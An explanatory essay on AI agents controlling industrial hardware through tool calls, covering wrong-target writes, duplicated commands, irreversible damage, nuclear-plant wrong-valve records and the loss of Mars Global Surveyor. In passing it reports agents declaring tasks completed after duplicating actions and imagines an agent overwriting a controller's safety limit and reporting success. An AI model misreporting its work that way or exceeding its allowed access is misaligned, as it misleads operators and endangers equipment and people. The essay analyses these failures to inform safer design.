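# AI agents operating hardware without a human pause: wrong targets and irreversible damage

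## What changes when an operator's action becomes a tool call

Most industrial equipment takes its commands from people. A plant operator closes a valve, an electrician opens a breaker, or a technician loads new software onto a circuit board. After deciding on a command, that person has time to check its target and value before it takes effect. This human pause may be as short as a glance at a label.

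An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself. Agents started with work inside computers, and engineers have begun to connect them to machinery. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, linked language models to a Siemens programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves. They then moved on to a spray-coating machine whose robot arm coated cable bundles on spoken command. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *IndustriConnect*, describe connectors between AI assistants and three common industrial protocols, which they tested on simulated industrial equipment. In such systems, a command can reach the machinery without a person pausing to check it, so if the agent picks the wrong valve, that valve closes. Some of these mistakes cause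 only a minute's delay, but others destroy equipment or material that no later command can restore.

### One command, two routes

Suppose an operator is told to close valve 12 on line B. They walk to line B, look for valve 12, read the tag, turn the wheel and watch the gauge. They might mishear the number, but repeating the instruction aloud would reveal the mistake. They might confuse lines A and B if the two look alike, but the sign on the line shows which is which. Valves 12 and 13 may sit side by side, with only the tag to tell them apart. After the wheel has turned, the gauge provides a final check. If the flow on line B has not dropped, some other valve has closed. Operators still pick wrong valves, but doing the job by hand gives them several chances to notice, without anyone having to program those checks.

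An agent operates the valve through a tool call, a structured message in which a model names a function and its arguments for software to execute. The usual format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. The protocol's own July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

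In MCP, a server program offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that lists the parameters and their types. A client program on the agent's side fetches the list and gives it to the model. When the model writes a call, the client passes it to the server, the server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. The model needs no training on the particular tools because it can discover them while it runs. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) recommends this feature for factories whose equipment changes often. A tool can operate one switch or run a whole machine routine. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), the model calls complete machine skills through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation.

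A call to close valve 12 might name a function `set_valve` with the arguments `line: "B"`, `valve: 12` and `state: "closed"`. A gateway below the server translates the call into numbers defined by an industrial protocol. The numbers travel over a bus, a cable that many devices share, to the actuator, which is the motor or solenoid that moves the valve.

| Stage | What stands for the valve | How the target can change | What would reveal it |
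|---|---|---|---|
| Model text | The words "valve 12 on line B" | The model loses "line B" in a long conversation, or fills a gap with a guess | The original instruction, set beside the model's version |
| Tool call | A function name and its arguments | The model picks the wrong function or invents an identifier | A look-up in the plant's equipment register |
| Server | The connection that offers the function | Lines A and B each have a server with a `set_valve` function | The server's name in the call record |
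| Gateway | A row in a table of names and addresses | Somebody rewired the plant and left the table as it was | An inspection of the table against the wiring |
| Bus address | A device number and an output number | One program counts from 1 and the next from 0 | A name or serial number read from the device |
| Actuator | A pair of wires | An installer crossed the wires of two valves | A position switch on the valve, or the flow on line B |

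The last three rows predate AI agents, since an operator at a control-room screen depends on the same gateway, bus and wiring. The agent adds the upper rows and changes who reads the evidence in the right-hand column. An operator can hear a pump change pitch without anyone planning for it, but an agent receives only what the tool returns, so someone has to build every such clue into the system.

MCP allows for a human pause but doesn't require one. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It adds that there should always be a human who can deny a call, but "should" in that document marks a recommendation, not a requirement. A server can also stop partway through a call to ask the user for confirmation, and since the July 2026 version it no longer has to hold a connection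 open to do so. The people who build the connection decide whether to use these checks, and the NSA reports that some client software has no way to make approvals a fixed rule. In a March post on tool labels (Model Context Protocol (2026)), the protocol's maintainers wrote that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing, which confines the agent to an environment where its mistakes do little harm. Sandboxing is sensible for code, but in a plant it covers only testing, for which Xavier and colleagues supply simulated devices, because a command must eventually reach a real valve to do any work.

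### Five ways for a command to go wrong

An identifier is the name, number, port or address that says which device or memory location a command is for. A *hallucinated identifier* is one that the model made up or guessed instead of reading it from a reliable source. For example, an agent that has seen the addresses of valves 10 and 11 might supply the address of valve 12 by continuing the series. That address may be wrong, because industrial addresses do not always follow the order of the names. On the controller that Hofmann and colleagues used, the variable "textfield1" had an address ending in 14 and "textfield2" had one ending in 13, so anyone who inferred the addresses from the names would have swapped them. The Model Context Protocol specification warns designers that identifiers with internal structure encourage guessing, and valve tags have that kind of structure.

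How often models guess depends a good deal on the information they are given. Hofmann and colleagues listed all four of a plant's variables, with addresses, in the model's instructions and gave 50 commands to each of five models. The models carried out 235 of the 250 correctly, and wrong addresses are not among the error types the paper lists. A real plant, however, may have thousands of variables. Some guesses also fail harmlessly. When Xavier and colleagues requested a register or variable that did not exist, their connectors returned an error every time, but an invented address that happens to match a real register or variable produces no such error.

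A *misrouted command* is correctly formed but reaches the wrong device. MCP makes tool names unique only within one server, so if the servers for lines A and B both offer `set_valve`, the client that merges their lists has to distinguish the two. The specification recommends adding a prefix and cautions that server names may also coincide. A wrong address on the bus can send a command to even more devices. In Modbus, a protocol in industrial use since 1979, a write to device address zero makes all attached devices change the specified output, according to the manual section *Force Single Coil*.

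A *wrong-target write* succeeds technically but changes the wrong device, register, disk or memory address. It often results from one of the errors above, but miscounting alone can also cause it. According to Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), millions of devices communicate through Modbus, a protocol that calls a single on/off output a coil. People number coils from 1, but Modbus messages number them from 0, which the *Open Modbus/TCP Specification* names as a potential source of confusion. If each valve is wired to the coil with the same number, an agent must send 11 to close valve 12, and sending 12 closes valve 13.

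The reply does not reveal the mistake. According to the passage of the standard quoted in uModbus' *Modbus Functions*, the normal response to such a write is an echo of the request, so the agent that sent 12 gets 12 back. A readback, which means reading the target's identity or state from the device itself to compare it with what was intended, does not necessarily help either. If the agent now reads the state at address 12, it gets "closed", which is the true state of valve 13. Xavier and colleagues included a valve test of this form, a write followed by a read of the same variable, and it passed in every run. The test shows that the value arrived, but not that the variable belongs to the right valve, and fixed scripts chose the variables in any case. A separate measurement, such as the flow on line B, would show whether the right valve had closed.

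The neighbouring address may control something other than a valve. According to the Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus*, one bit at one memory location in a motor drive is the command to run in reverse.

In a *wrong unit* error, the command reaches the right target with the wrong quantity. If an agent means 80 degrees Celsius but sends 80 to a controller that works in Fahrenheit, the vessel settles at about 27 degrees Celsius. Checks on data type and range miss this because 80 is a valid value in both scales. The variable list in Hofmann's trial gave "temperature" as a 16-bit integer and recorded no unit. Sign errors, which are closely related, were the most common type in that trial, accounting for nine of the sixteen errors. For example, GPT-5 raised the motor speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10.

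The last of the five is the *command repeated after a false error*. The device carries out the request, but its reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this mistake as equating "no response" with "no effect". An agent that makes it will send the command again. This is harmless for valve 12, because a closed valve stays closed, but a dosing pump that receives "add 5 litres" twice adds 10. Relative commands like this are the dangerous ones, and a model can double them even when no message is lost. In Hofmann's trial, one model misread its own tool result, repeated the call and raised the motor speed by 40 instead of the commanded 20.

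Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured this failure over 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models. When an immediate check could show whether the first attempt had worked, the strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. Duplicates rose to 56% when the first request was still under way, because the check found nothing, the agent sent the command again, and then the original arrived as well. They reached 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li's six services handle things like bills, tickets and email, so the percentages do not carry over to a factory. An agent in a factory still cannot tell a lost command from a slow one, however often it checks, unless it knows the longest a command can take.

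Software can prevent duplicate actions with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry so that the receiver executes the request only once. In Li's simulation, offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents do not always use the keys correctly. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received a valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models did not make this mistake. Keys do not help with much hardware, because the receiver has to recognise them. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce safe repetition, and the serial Modbus message for switching a coil has fields for device, function, coil, value and checksum, but no space for a key.

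### Whether an agent notices its own mistake

With duplicates, the agent typically does not know that anything is wrong. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) examined the same problem for wrong tools and wrong parameter values. The researchers built 200 cases from runs in which a model had been solving a task correctly with web services. They cut each run off partway, added one faulty step and the reply it produced, and let the model under test continue. In one version, the faulty step called a random tool unrelated to the request. In another, it called the right tool with one value altered at random. They measured how many tasks the model still completed, compared with the same runs without the planted fault.

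GPT-4o lost 1.9 percentage points after a wrong tool and 2.4 after a wrong value. Models with downloadable weights usually lost more after a wrong value. The large version of Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing after a wrong tool and 13.0 points after a wrong value, and the small version of InternLM2.5 lost 7.5 and 23.3 points, respectively. The small Llama 3.1 was an exception, losing 14.4 points after a wrong tool and 13.0 after a wrong value. Size did not help much with wrong values, since a version of Qwen2.5 one-tenth the size lost 13.6 points.

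Xiong and colleagues explain the result by saying that models tended to trust the reply to a wrong value and continue. This is plausible because an irrelevant tool returns something visibly irrelevant, while the right tool with a wrong value returns a well-formed answer about the wrong thing, much as a Modbus device echoes the wrong coil. All the models in the study are old by now, and GPT-4o was already nearly immune, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current agents. A more important limit for hardware is that the study counted a case as a recovery if the task was eventually finished. That is fair for web services, where another call can usually replace a bad one, but on line B the planted mistake would have closed a valve before the agent recovered.

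### Why software forgives and equipment may not

After a wrong write in software, the old state is often recoverable. A backup holds a copy of the database, a version history holds earlier drafts of a file, and a transaction groups several changes so that the database either makes all of them or returns to its earlier state. Researchers are building the same facilities for agents. Li lists half a dozen such systems, including AgentRewind, which can return an agent's workspace to an earlier point but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. These methods all work because the earlier state was information, which a computer can easily copy before it changes anything. Such copies can't reverse what software does beyond its own records. Nobody can unsend an email, and Li counts a double charge as an error even after the refund, because the customer still paid twice.

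An action is irreversible if no later command can undo its effect, so that recovery requires repair, replacement or new material, or is impossible. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists "irreversible tool chains" among the characteristic failures of agents and connects them with the step from producing text to acting directly on an environment. An action on physical equipment can become irreversible in at least four ways.

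First, an action can be irreversible because it uses up material or energy. Once the spray-coating machine has put polymer on the wrong stretch of cable, a stop command ends the spraying but doesn't remove the polymer. Acid in the wrong tank is the same problem at a larger scale. Second, an action can stress a part past its limit. If an agent closes the valve at the outlet of a running pump, the trapped liquid heats up until a seal fails. Reopening the valve restores the flow but doesn't repair the seal.

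Some device settings can be written only once. Many microchips have fuses that a programming tool burns to set an option permanently, such as a lock against reading out the software, and no command can restore a burnt fuse. A command can also prevent a device from receiving later ones. An agent that overwrites a device's start-up program, changes its network address to an unknown one or cuts the power to its gateway may cause no mechanical damage but still leave no way to send a correction. Engineers call a device bricked when it no longer starts and its normal update route cannot restore it.

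Whether a command can do irreversible damage often depends on the state of the plant rather than on the command. Closing valve 12 is harmless while the pump is off but may cause damage while it is running. MCP lets a server mark a tool as destructive or as safe to repeat, but the label is fixed and covers the whole tool, so `set_valve` has the same label for every valve at all times. MCP's maintainers describe the labels as hints and advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for real guarantees. They have not yet settled whether some labels should depend on circumstances. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) repeats the common advice that an agent should stop for human confirmation before irreversible actions. This is good advice, but someone has to know beforehand which actions are irreversible. An interlock, a mechanism in hardware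 or separate logic that blocks a dangerous action whoever commands it, avoids part of this difficulty because it can take its signal from the pump.

### How many errors get through

Three quantities determine how often a wrong target slips past. Let N be the number of actions per day, p the chance that an action has the wrong target, and c the share of those errors that somebody or something catches in time. Then the expected number of uncaught errors per day is

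N × p × (1 − c).

The figures in the following table are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Case (invented figures) | N | p | c | Uncaught errors per day | One error in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 20 | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 500 days |
| Agent without checks | 2,000 | 1/10,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 days |
| Agent without checks, operator's workload | 20 | 1/10,000 | 0 | 0.002 | 500 days |
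| Agent with modest checks, operator's workload | 20 | 1/10,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Agent with strict checks, full workload | 2,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 1,000 days |

The agent in the second row picks the wrong target a tenth as often as the operator but lets through a hundred times as many errors. This difference comes entirely from the number of actions, not from the missing pause. In the third row, where the agent has the operator's workload, the two let through equally many errors, because the agent's lower rate of wrong targets exactly offsets the operator's better chance of catching them. A staff of operators performing 2,000 actions a day at the same standard would also have an uncaught error every five days.

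The agent is safer than the operator whenever its N × p × (1 − c) is smaller. With these figures and equal workloads, any check is enough, and one that catches half the errors doubles the interval to 1,000 days. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the operator takes 20, the checks have to catch more than 99% of errors, or p has to fall below one in a million, for the agent to be safer. A person approving 2,000 calls a day could hardly give each one the attention needed to catch that many errors, but automatic checks might catch them.

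The formula gives an average, but an agent's errors may come in bunches, possibly after months without any. An operator who confuses two valves on Monday will probably get them right on Tuesday, whereas a shifted row in a gateway table sends every command for valve 12 to valve 13 until someone corrects the table.

The value of c also depends on whether the action can be reversed. An operator who closes the wrong valve, sees the wrong gauge fall and reopens the valve within a minute has caught the error, provided nothing has broken. For an irreversible action, only checks made before the command count toward c, which excludes the gauge reading.

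## Wrong valves in nuclear plants: errors made with the human pause in place

US nuclear plants have an unusually detailed record of people operating the wrong equipment, because the plants must report many such errors to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In most of the cases below, which date from the 1980s, the operator had instructions, walked to the equipment and had time to look at it before touching it, but this pause did not prevent the error.

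This mistake is easy to make in nuclear plants because they contain so many duplicates. A site often has two nearly identical reactors, called units. Each unit has parallel sets of safety systems, called trains, so that one can take over if another fails. Many valves therefore have a duplicate with almost the same name.

### Five days at Turkey Point

Units 3 and 4 of the Turkey Point plant in Florida shared three auxiliary feedwater pumps. When the main supply fails, these pumps send water to the steam generators to remove the heat a reactor still gives off after shutdown. In April 1983, Unit 3 was running at full power, Unit 4 was down for refuelling and repairs, and one pump was out of service. Unit 3 depended on the other two, which were driven by steam, so their steam valves had to stay open.

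Workers were adding a second set of steam lines at the time. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, an operator was given two tags on the morning of 14 April and told to close two valves on the new lines and hang the tags on them. The tags also mentioned the valves on the existing lines. At about 6 a.m. on 19 April, the same operator reported that the valves on the existing lines were closed. The two tags were hanging on them. Of the two valves he should have closed, one was closed without a tag and the other was open. Staff reopened the valves on the existing lines and by 7:35 had tested both pumps successfully.

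The plant's rules required a second person to verify the retagging, but nobody did, so nobody could prove that the operator had closed the wrong valves on 14 April. In its covering letter, *Proposed Civil Penalty* (1983), the NRC assumed that he had and proposed a fine of $100,000. A fine for five separate daily violations could have reached $320,000, but the doubt about the dates counted in the utility's favour.

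Plant staff also checked the system twice per shift during those days but missed the closed valves. Denton (1983), in *Proposed Abnormal Occurrence*, thought this suggested sabotage strongly enough that the official account should address it, especially since a draft had called it "virtually impossible" to mistake these valves for others. The utility had considered tampering and ruled it out. Persinko and Ramey-Smith (1986), in *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*, give a more ordinary explanation for the failed verification. An operator looked only at the locks, which can hold a valve open or shut, and not at the valves' positions. They also noted overtime, with seven 8-hour days and nine 12-hour days worked without a day off.

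Reopening the valves undid the error, and nothing had broken. But if Unit 3 had lost its main feedwater during those five days, the backup pumps would have had no steam to drive them.

### What lay behind 35 errors

Turkey Point prompted the NRC to look for similar events, and it found 27, including Turkey Point, between January 1981 and about August 1983. All 27 were human errors, according to the abstract of the study's journal version, *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train* (1984). Nineteen of them happened during maintenance and surveillance testing, 16 of those near full power. The NRC's later summary, *Issue 102*, has the same breakdown. Persinko and Ramey-Smith write that 19 of the 27 resulted from human error, which wrongly suggests that equipment failed in the other eight.

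To find out why people chose the wrong equipment, Persinko and Ramey-Smith's team visited ten plants and examined 35 events. Where possible, they interviewed the person who had made the error, along with operations, maintenance and training staff. They also walked through the plants and photographed the equipment, then judged which of ten factors had contributed to each event. The *primary contributor* is the dominant or only known factor, without which the error would in most cases probably not have happened. A *secondary contributor* makes the primary one worse. An event can have several secondary contributors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

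| Contributor | Events | Share of 35 | As primary | As secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 19 | 54% | 11 | 8 |
| Training or inexperience | 15 | 43% | 5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 13 | 37% | 5 | 8 |
| Physical stress (fatigue, heat, cramped spaces) | 9 | 26% | 1 | 8 |
| Communications | 6 | 17% | 3 | 3 |
| Mind set (expecting the next job to be like the last) | 6 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| Layout or equipment design | 6 | 17% | 4 | 2 |
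| Being rushed | 4 | 11% | 0 | 4 |
| Drawings | 2 | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Interruption of work | 2 | 6% | 1 | 1 |

Labelling was the primary contributor more than twice as often as any other factor. Labelling, training or procedures was the primary contributor in 21 events (60%), and haste in none.

These shares do not measure how much a bad label raises the risk of an error. Measuring that would require knowing how often people found the right valve despite a bad label, and many must have done so. In some areas of the D. C. Cook plant, the only labels were duct tape and marker pen. The team also did not count the total number of operations, so the study gives no value for p, the chance that an action has the wrong target. The official records are also incomplete. In one event, an operator burned up the motor of a reactor coolant pump at great personal risk, but the plant did not have to report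 it because it had broken no technical specification.

The errors continued after the NRC sent plants two notices about them in 1984. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-25* (1987) reports more than 200 events since 1981 and no substantial change in the rate per reactor-year. The figures in Black's *Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit / Wrong Train / Wrong Component* (1987) add up to 248 events by the end of 1986, or about 41 a year. Either the notices did little, or more complete reporting hid an improvement. The rate seemed to be higher at plants with little operating experience, which fits the large share of errors attributed to training. The NRC closed the matter in 1988 without new requirements.

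Most of the early events had limited safety significance, because they were short or a duplicate system was available. A few did irreversible damage. At Quad Cities in November 1983, a worker shut off cooling water to the wrong heat exchanger, which overheated and ruptured. At Calvert Cliffs in April 1987, an operator sent to close a spray valve on Unit 1 closed the one on Unit 2. Because the Unit 1 valve stayed open, about 4,000 gallons (15,000 litres) of borated water sprayed into the Unit 1 containment building, where electrical terminal boxes were open. The harm came from the valve the operator hadn't touched, so anyone who checks a command for side effects on the wrong device also has to ask what happens if the right device does nothing.

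### Labels, keys, procedures and scanners

Turkey Point had a second event six months after the first, on 2 October 1983. An operator went to lock two containment spray valves closed on Unit 3, which was shutting down, but closed the valves on Unit 4, which was at power. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984), the valves on the two units had identical tags, and the same keys opened the locks on both. The operator was not carrying his instruction sheet. A replacement operator later found Unit 3's valves open and closed them, unaware of the mistake on Unit 4. According to the utility's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), Unit 4's spray system may have been isolated for as long as 50½ hours.

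The plant then bought locks whose keys fitted only one unit, coloured them red for Unit 3 and green for Unit 4, and put unit signs on the doors. Yaeger (1983), in *Management Action*, expected this to prevent a recurrence unless somebody took the wrong key and failed to read a sign six inches high and a foot wide. Different keys protect better than different labels because a key that does not fit stops even an inattentive operator.

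Other plants worked on how components were labelled. Salem used a computer system that gave each of about 30,000 components a unique label and printed matching worksheets and tags for operators. Peach Bottom put bar codes on its labels and planned to have operators scan them with hand-held readers to confirm each component on the spot. By 1986 the plant had labelled 13,000 of its roughly 40,000 manual valves but had not started scanning.

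Some operators working on one unit followed the steps for the other because a single procedure covered both. Some procedures also required staff to write out the valve numbers each time, and they sometimes wrote the wrong ones. Plants responded with separate procedures for each unit and preprinted valve lists, but often changed only the procedure involved in the latest error. Turkey Point was making all its shared procedures unit-specific. After most events, however, plants only disciplined or counselled the people involved and left the labels and procedures unchanged.

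A bar code scanner checks the component against the worksheet, so it cannot detect an error in the worksheet itself. *Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train* (Heltemes, 1984) describes such an error at the Trojan plant. The written order listed the valves of the wrong train, and staff closed them as instructed. A scanner would have confirmed that each valve matched the order. A maintenance worker found the mistake about three hours later, when he checked the order before starting work on the pump.

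Operators can overlook or explain away signs that they are at the wrong equipment. A French report attached to Heltemes' memo describes two cases from April 1984. At Bugey, an operator looking for valve 3 ANG 31 VL operated valve 2 ANG 31 VL, although his instruction sheet and the label in front of him were both correct. He had to pass through Unit 2's electrical rooms to reach Unit 3's, and he stopped too early. At Blayais a week later, a tired assistant supervisor went through a marked door into the wrong unit at night. He was surprised to find the equipment running but decided that the operating staff had forgotten to switch it off. He switched it off himself, and the reactor tripped.

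### Why a second person may miss the same mistake

Independent verification means that a second qualified person checks the work separately. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) says that both people should work independently and sign for what they found. Control room instruments can sometimes replace one of the checks, and so can an equipment test if it covers everything that the work changed. Running a pump in a closed loop, for example, may not show whether the valves beyond the loop are open.

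Persinko and Ramey-Smith found four events from 1983 and 1984 in which staff had misunderstood the requirement. At D. C. Cook, verification procedures emphasised recording the number on a valve's seal, so people could complete the form without checking the valve's position. At LaSalle, an electrician put a jumper wire into the wrong unit's panel. The verifier, who Heltemes notes had been with the electrician during the installation, did not catch the error. Someone who walks to the panel with a colleague probably already believes it is the right one. At McGuire, a procedure written for eight inverters across both units confused the second checker as well.

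A second check catches fewer errors when the checker shares the operator's assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator picks the wrong valve once in 1,000 jobs and an independent checker misses one error in ten. A wrong valve then gets past both people once in 10,000 jobs. If the checker adopts the operator's assumption half the time, and always misses the error when that happens, the checker misses 55% of errors. A wrong valve then gets past both people about once in 1,800 jobs, even though both still sign the paperwork.

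The NRC's version of the check also comes after the work, which is too late for an irreversible action. After an operator confused Service Water Pump 13 with Saltwater Pump 13, Calvert Cliffs required anyone operating the manual disconnect switches for such pumps to show a second operator that they had the right switch before touching it. The check is somewhat less independent because the two operators stand side by side, but the second operator can stop the action before it happens.

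A physical effect can be better evidence than a second person's opinion that the right valve or breaker was moved. Under new instructions at Turkey Point in October 1983, staff could accept the correct change in a system measurement as proof. But the measurement must be sound. *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (Trager, 1984) describes a steam valve at the Ginna plant that had tripped shut while the control-room light still showed it as ready. Insulation debris had kept the valve from moving far enough to work the switch behind the light. An operator discovered the problem by looking at the valve on a routine walk.

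### What carries over to agents

Two valves with identical tags cause much the same problem as two entries with the same name in a device registry, the list an agent's software uses to look up addresses. At LaSalle, staff ignored some labels because they did not trust them. An agent would probably trust an outdated registry entry unless someone told it not to, and entries easily become outdated when device names change on reconnection.

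Prompts can be shared between lines as procedures were in nuclear plants, and an engineer who reuses line A's prompt for line B may leave one address unchanged. An agent that writes out addresses from memory for each job repeats the practice that led nuclear staff to copy the wrong valve numbers. The plants' remedies also apply to agents. Software can fill in one line's identifiers from a maintained list, and it can read a device's serial number before a write, as the Peach Bottom scanner was supposed to do. Login credentials that work on only one line at a time would serve the same purpose as Turkey Point's separate keys. Adding "be careful to choose the right valve" to the prompt is closer to counselling the operator than to these safeguards.

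Independent verification can also be used with AI agents, but it has the same weakness. Two copies of a model that read the same wrong registry entry will probably agree on the wrong address. A person who approves a call based on the agent's summary is in much the same position as the verifier at LaSalle, and some people also approve agents' requests too readily. A useful second check needs a different source of information, such as the original work order or a flow meter.

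Fatigue does not carry over to AI agents, but physical stress was the primary contributor in only one of the 35 events, and haste in none. Excluding every event in which either played any part still leaves at least 22. Mind set may carry over, since a model can also fill a gap with a guess, but plant records from the 1980s are no evidence of how often models do this.

The records also cannot show how much the human pause helps, because they contain only the errors that got past it. An operator who reaches for the wrong valve, reads the tag and moves to the right one leaves no report. The records do show that an operator who pauses needs something reliable to check the target against, which identical tags could not provide. They also show that people caught some errors later, while doing something else. At the FitzPatrick plant, technicians calibrated the speed instruments of the wrong turbine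 and reported a reading more than 40% over the limit. Their supervisor wondered why it was so high and found that they had worked on the wrong system. An agent might have adjusted the instrument and reported success unless its designers had told it to stop at odd readings. Curiosity like the supervisor's led people to return many valves to their proper positions, but it could not have saved the heat exchanger at Quad Cities.

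## Commands to spacecraft: a wrong memory address, a skipped check and a drive planned by AI

Controllers can't inspect a spacecraft in person and know only what it transmits, much like an AI agent that sees only what a tool returns. Unlike the agent, they have time to check commands on the ground before sending them. Even so, one faulty upload led to the loss of the US orbiter Mars Global Surveyor, and another ended the Soviet mission Phobos 1. In December 2025, NASA let an AI model plan two drives for its Perseverance rover, and engineers simulated and reviewed the commands before sending them.

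### How Mars Global Surveyor ran out of power

NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 and extended its mission four times. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and a Lockheed Martin team in Denver operated the spacecraft. NASA lost contact with it on 2 November 2006. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA internal review board, traces the loss to a minor housekeeping task that began 14 months earlier.

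The spacecraft had two redundant control systems, and the team meant to keep their settings identical. One setting was the angle of the main antenna in contingency mode, a protective state that the spacecraft enters automatically after a fault. This angle needed occasional updates. In September 2005, the team updated the two systems on separate occasions and typed the angle with slightly different precision, as if one system had received 41.3 and the other 41.28 (invented figures). The difference had no practical effect, but a later readout of the full memory revealed it, and the team set out to correct it.

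In June 2006, the team sent the correction as a direct memory command, which writes data to a numbered address in the onboard computer, but the addresses were wrong. Such a command contains a value and an address but does not identify what the value is for, so the computer could not detect that an antenna angle was going to the wrong place. The data corrupted two unrelated parameters: the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and the antenna's contingency angle.

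NASA does not give the addresses, but a small error in the address is enough to damage two settings at once. Suppose the array limit is stored at address 500 and the antenna angle at addresses 501 and 502. If someone sends a correct two-part angle to 500 instead of 501, the first part replaces the array limit and the second part goes into 501, where the first part should be.

Nobody noticed the error for five months. On 2 November, controllers sent commands to turn the solar arrays away from the Sun, a routine way to control temperature. One array's limits were disabled, so it drove against its mechanical stop. The onboard software then misread three situations.

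| What happened | How the software treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The array pushed against its stop | As a stuck pivot | The spacecraft switched to a backup drive controller and entered contingency mode |
| In the contingency orientation, direct sunlight overheated a battery | As an overcharged battery | The software ended that battery's charging too early on every orbit |
| The antenna used the corrupted angle | As the direction of Earth | No usable signal reached the controllers |

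The other battery kept charging, but it could not support the load the two normally shared. NASA says both were probably empty within 12 hours, while JPL gives a figure of 11 hours.

During a scheduled 13-minute contact that day, the spacecraft reported numerous alarms, including the stuck drive, but also that the array was turning freely on the backup hardware. Controllers saw no sign of immediate danger and called in engineers to investigate. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers on Earth picked up nothing. Radio science equipment that happened to be running had recorded a faint signal from the spacecraft hours after the fault, but the team discovered this only during the following week. Attempts to photograph the spacecraft from two other Mars orbiters failed, and NASA ended the recovery effort on 28 January 2007.

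### A successful write with a delayed effect

The June command executed as written, so reading back the addresses it had used would have returned the values the team had sent, just as reading coil 12 returns the true state of valve 13. Comparing the whole memory before and after the upload would have been more useful, because it would have shown the unintended change to the array limits. The team could read out the full memory, which was how it had found the harmless mismatch. Comparing the two control systems with each other is a weaker test, because they would still match if the same wrong address had been sent to both.

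The effect came late because a limit matters only when something approaches it, and the contingency angle matters only in contingency mode. The error became irreversible only when the spacecraft first used the bad values on 2 November. Until then, another upload could have restored both settings, so a check that found the error at any time in those five months would have counted toward c, the share of errors caught in time.

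The delay also made the fault harder to understand. The command sent on 2 November was correct, and a reviewer who examined it alone would have approved it. A Lockheed Martin engineer found the June upload only through a fault analysis after the loss. An agent could easily leave a similar hidden fault. It might overwrite a pressure limit in a controller during a maintenance job, report success and finish its session. The limit might first matter months later, when an operator or another agent sends a sensible command. Investigators would need a record of every write to stored settings, with the old and new values, as well as a log of the hours before the accident.

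The Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi had a similar delayed failure in 2016. According to jatan.space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*, the satellite was already spinning out of control when a wrong command, uploaded earlier, fired its thrusters and sped up the spin, and the satellite broke apart.

On Mars Global Surveyor, the faulty write damaged both the array limits and the antenna angle, so controllers lost the link they needed to see the emergency and correct it. With only the array limits damaged, they would probably have had a signal and several hours to notice the hot battery and turn the spacecraft. The wrong antenna angle would have had no effect by itself until some other fault triggered contingency mode. Settings that a device needs to regain contact therefore deserve stricter protection than the rest, since operators can correct most other settings while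 the link works. In a plant, these settings would include a controller's network address and the configuration of the gateway in front of it.

### What the review board found

According to the board, the Lockheed Martin team had followed its procedures, but the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors, so reminding the team to follow them would not have helped. At Turkey Point, by contrast, nobody carried out a verification that the rules required.

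The board also criticized the spacecraft's fault protection. It had responded to a supposedly stuck array by turning the spacecraft to an orientation that was unsafe for a battery, and it had sent too little data to Earth about the original fault. According to JPL, the safety response did not check that the new orientation was thermally safe. This response did more damage than the original fault, since an array resting against its stop does not drain a battery.

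The array limits were a software safeguard, but they were stored in memory that an upload could overwrite. The mechanical stop held, and no upload could have changed it. An engineer who gives an agent write access to a controller should check whether the agent can also overwrite the controller's own safety limits.

Budgets and staff had shrunk during the mission extensions, as is typical for long missions. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, though it judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also found that nobody had assessed the risk from normal staff turnover, and that there should have been periodic reviews of whether the control parameters still suited the state of the spacecraft. Training was excellent for some positions but uneven across the team. These conditions make an error more likely to go uncaught, but the preliminary report does not explain how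 the wrong addresses got into the command.

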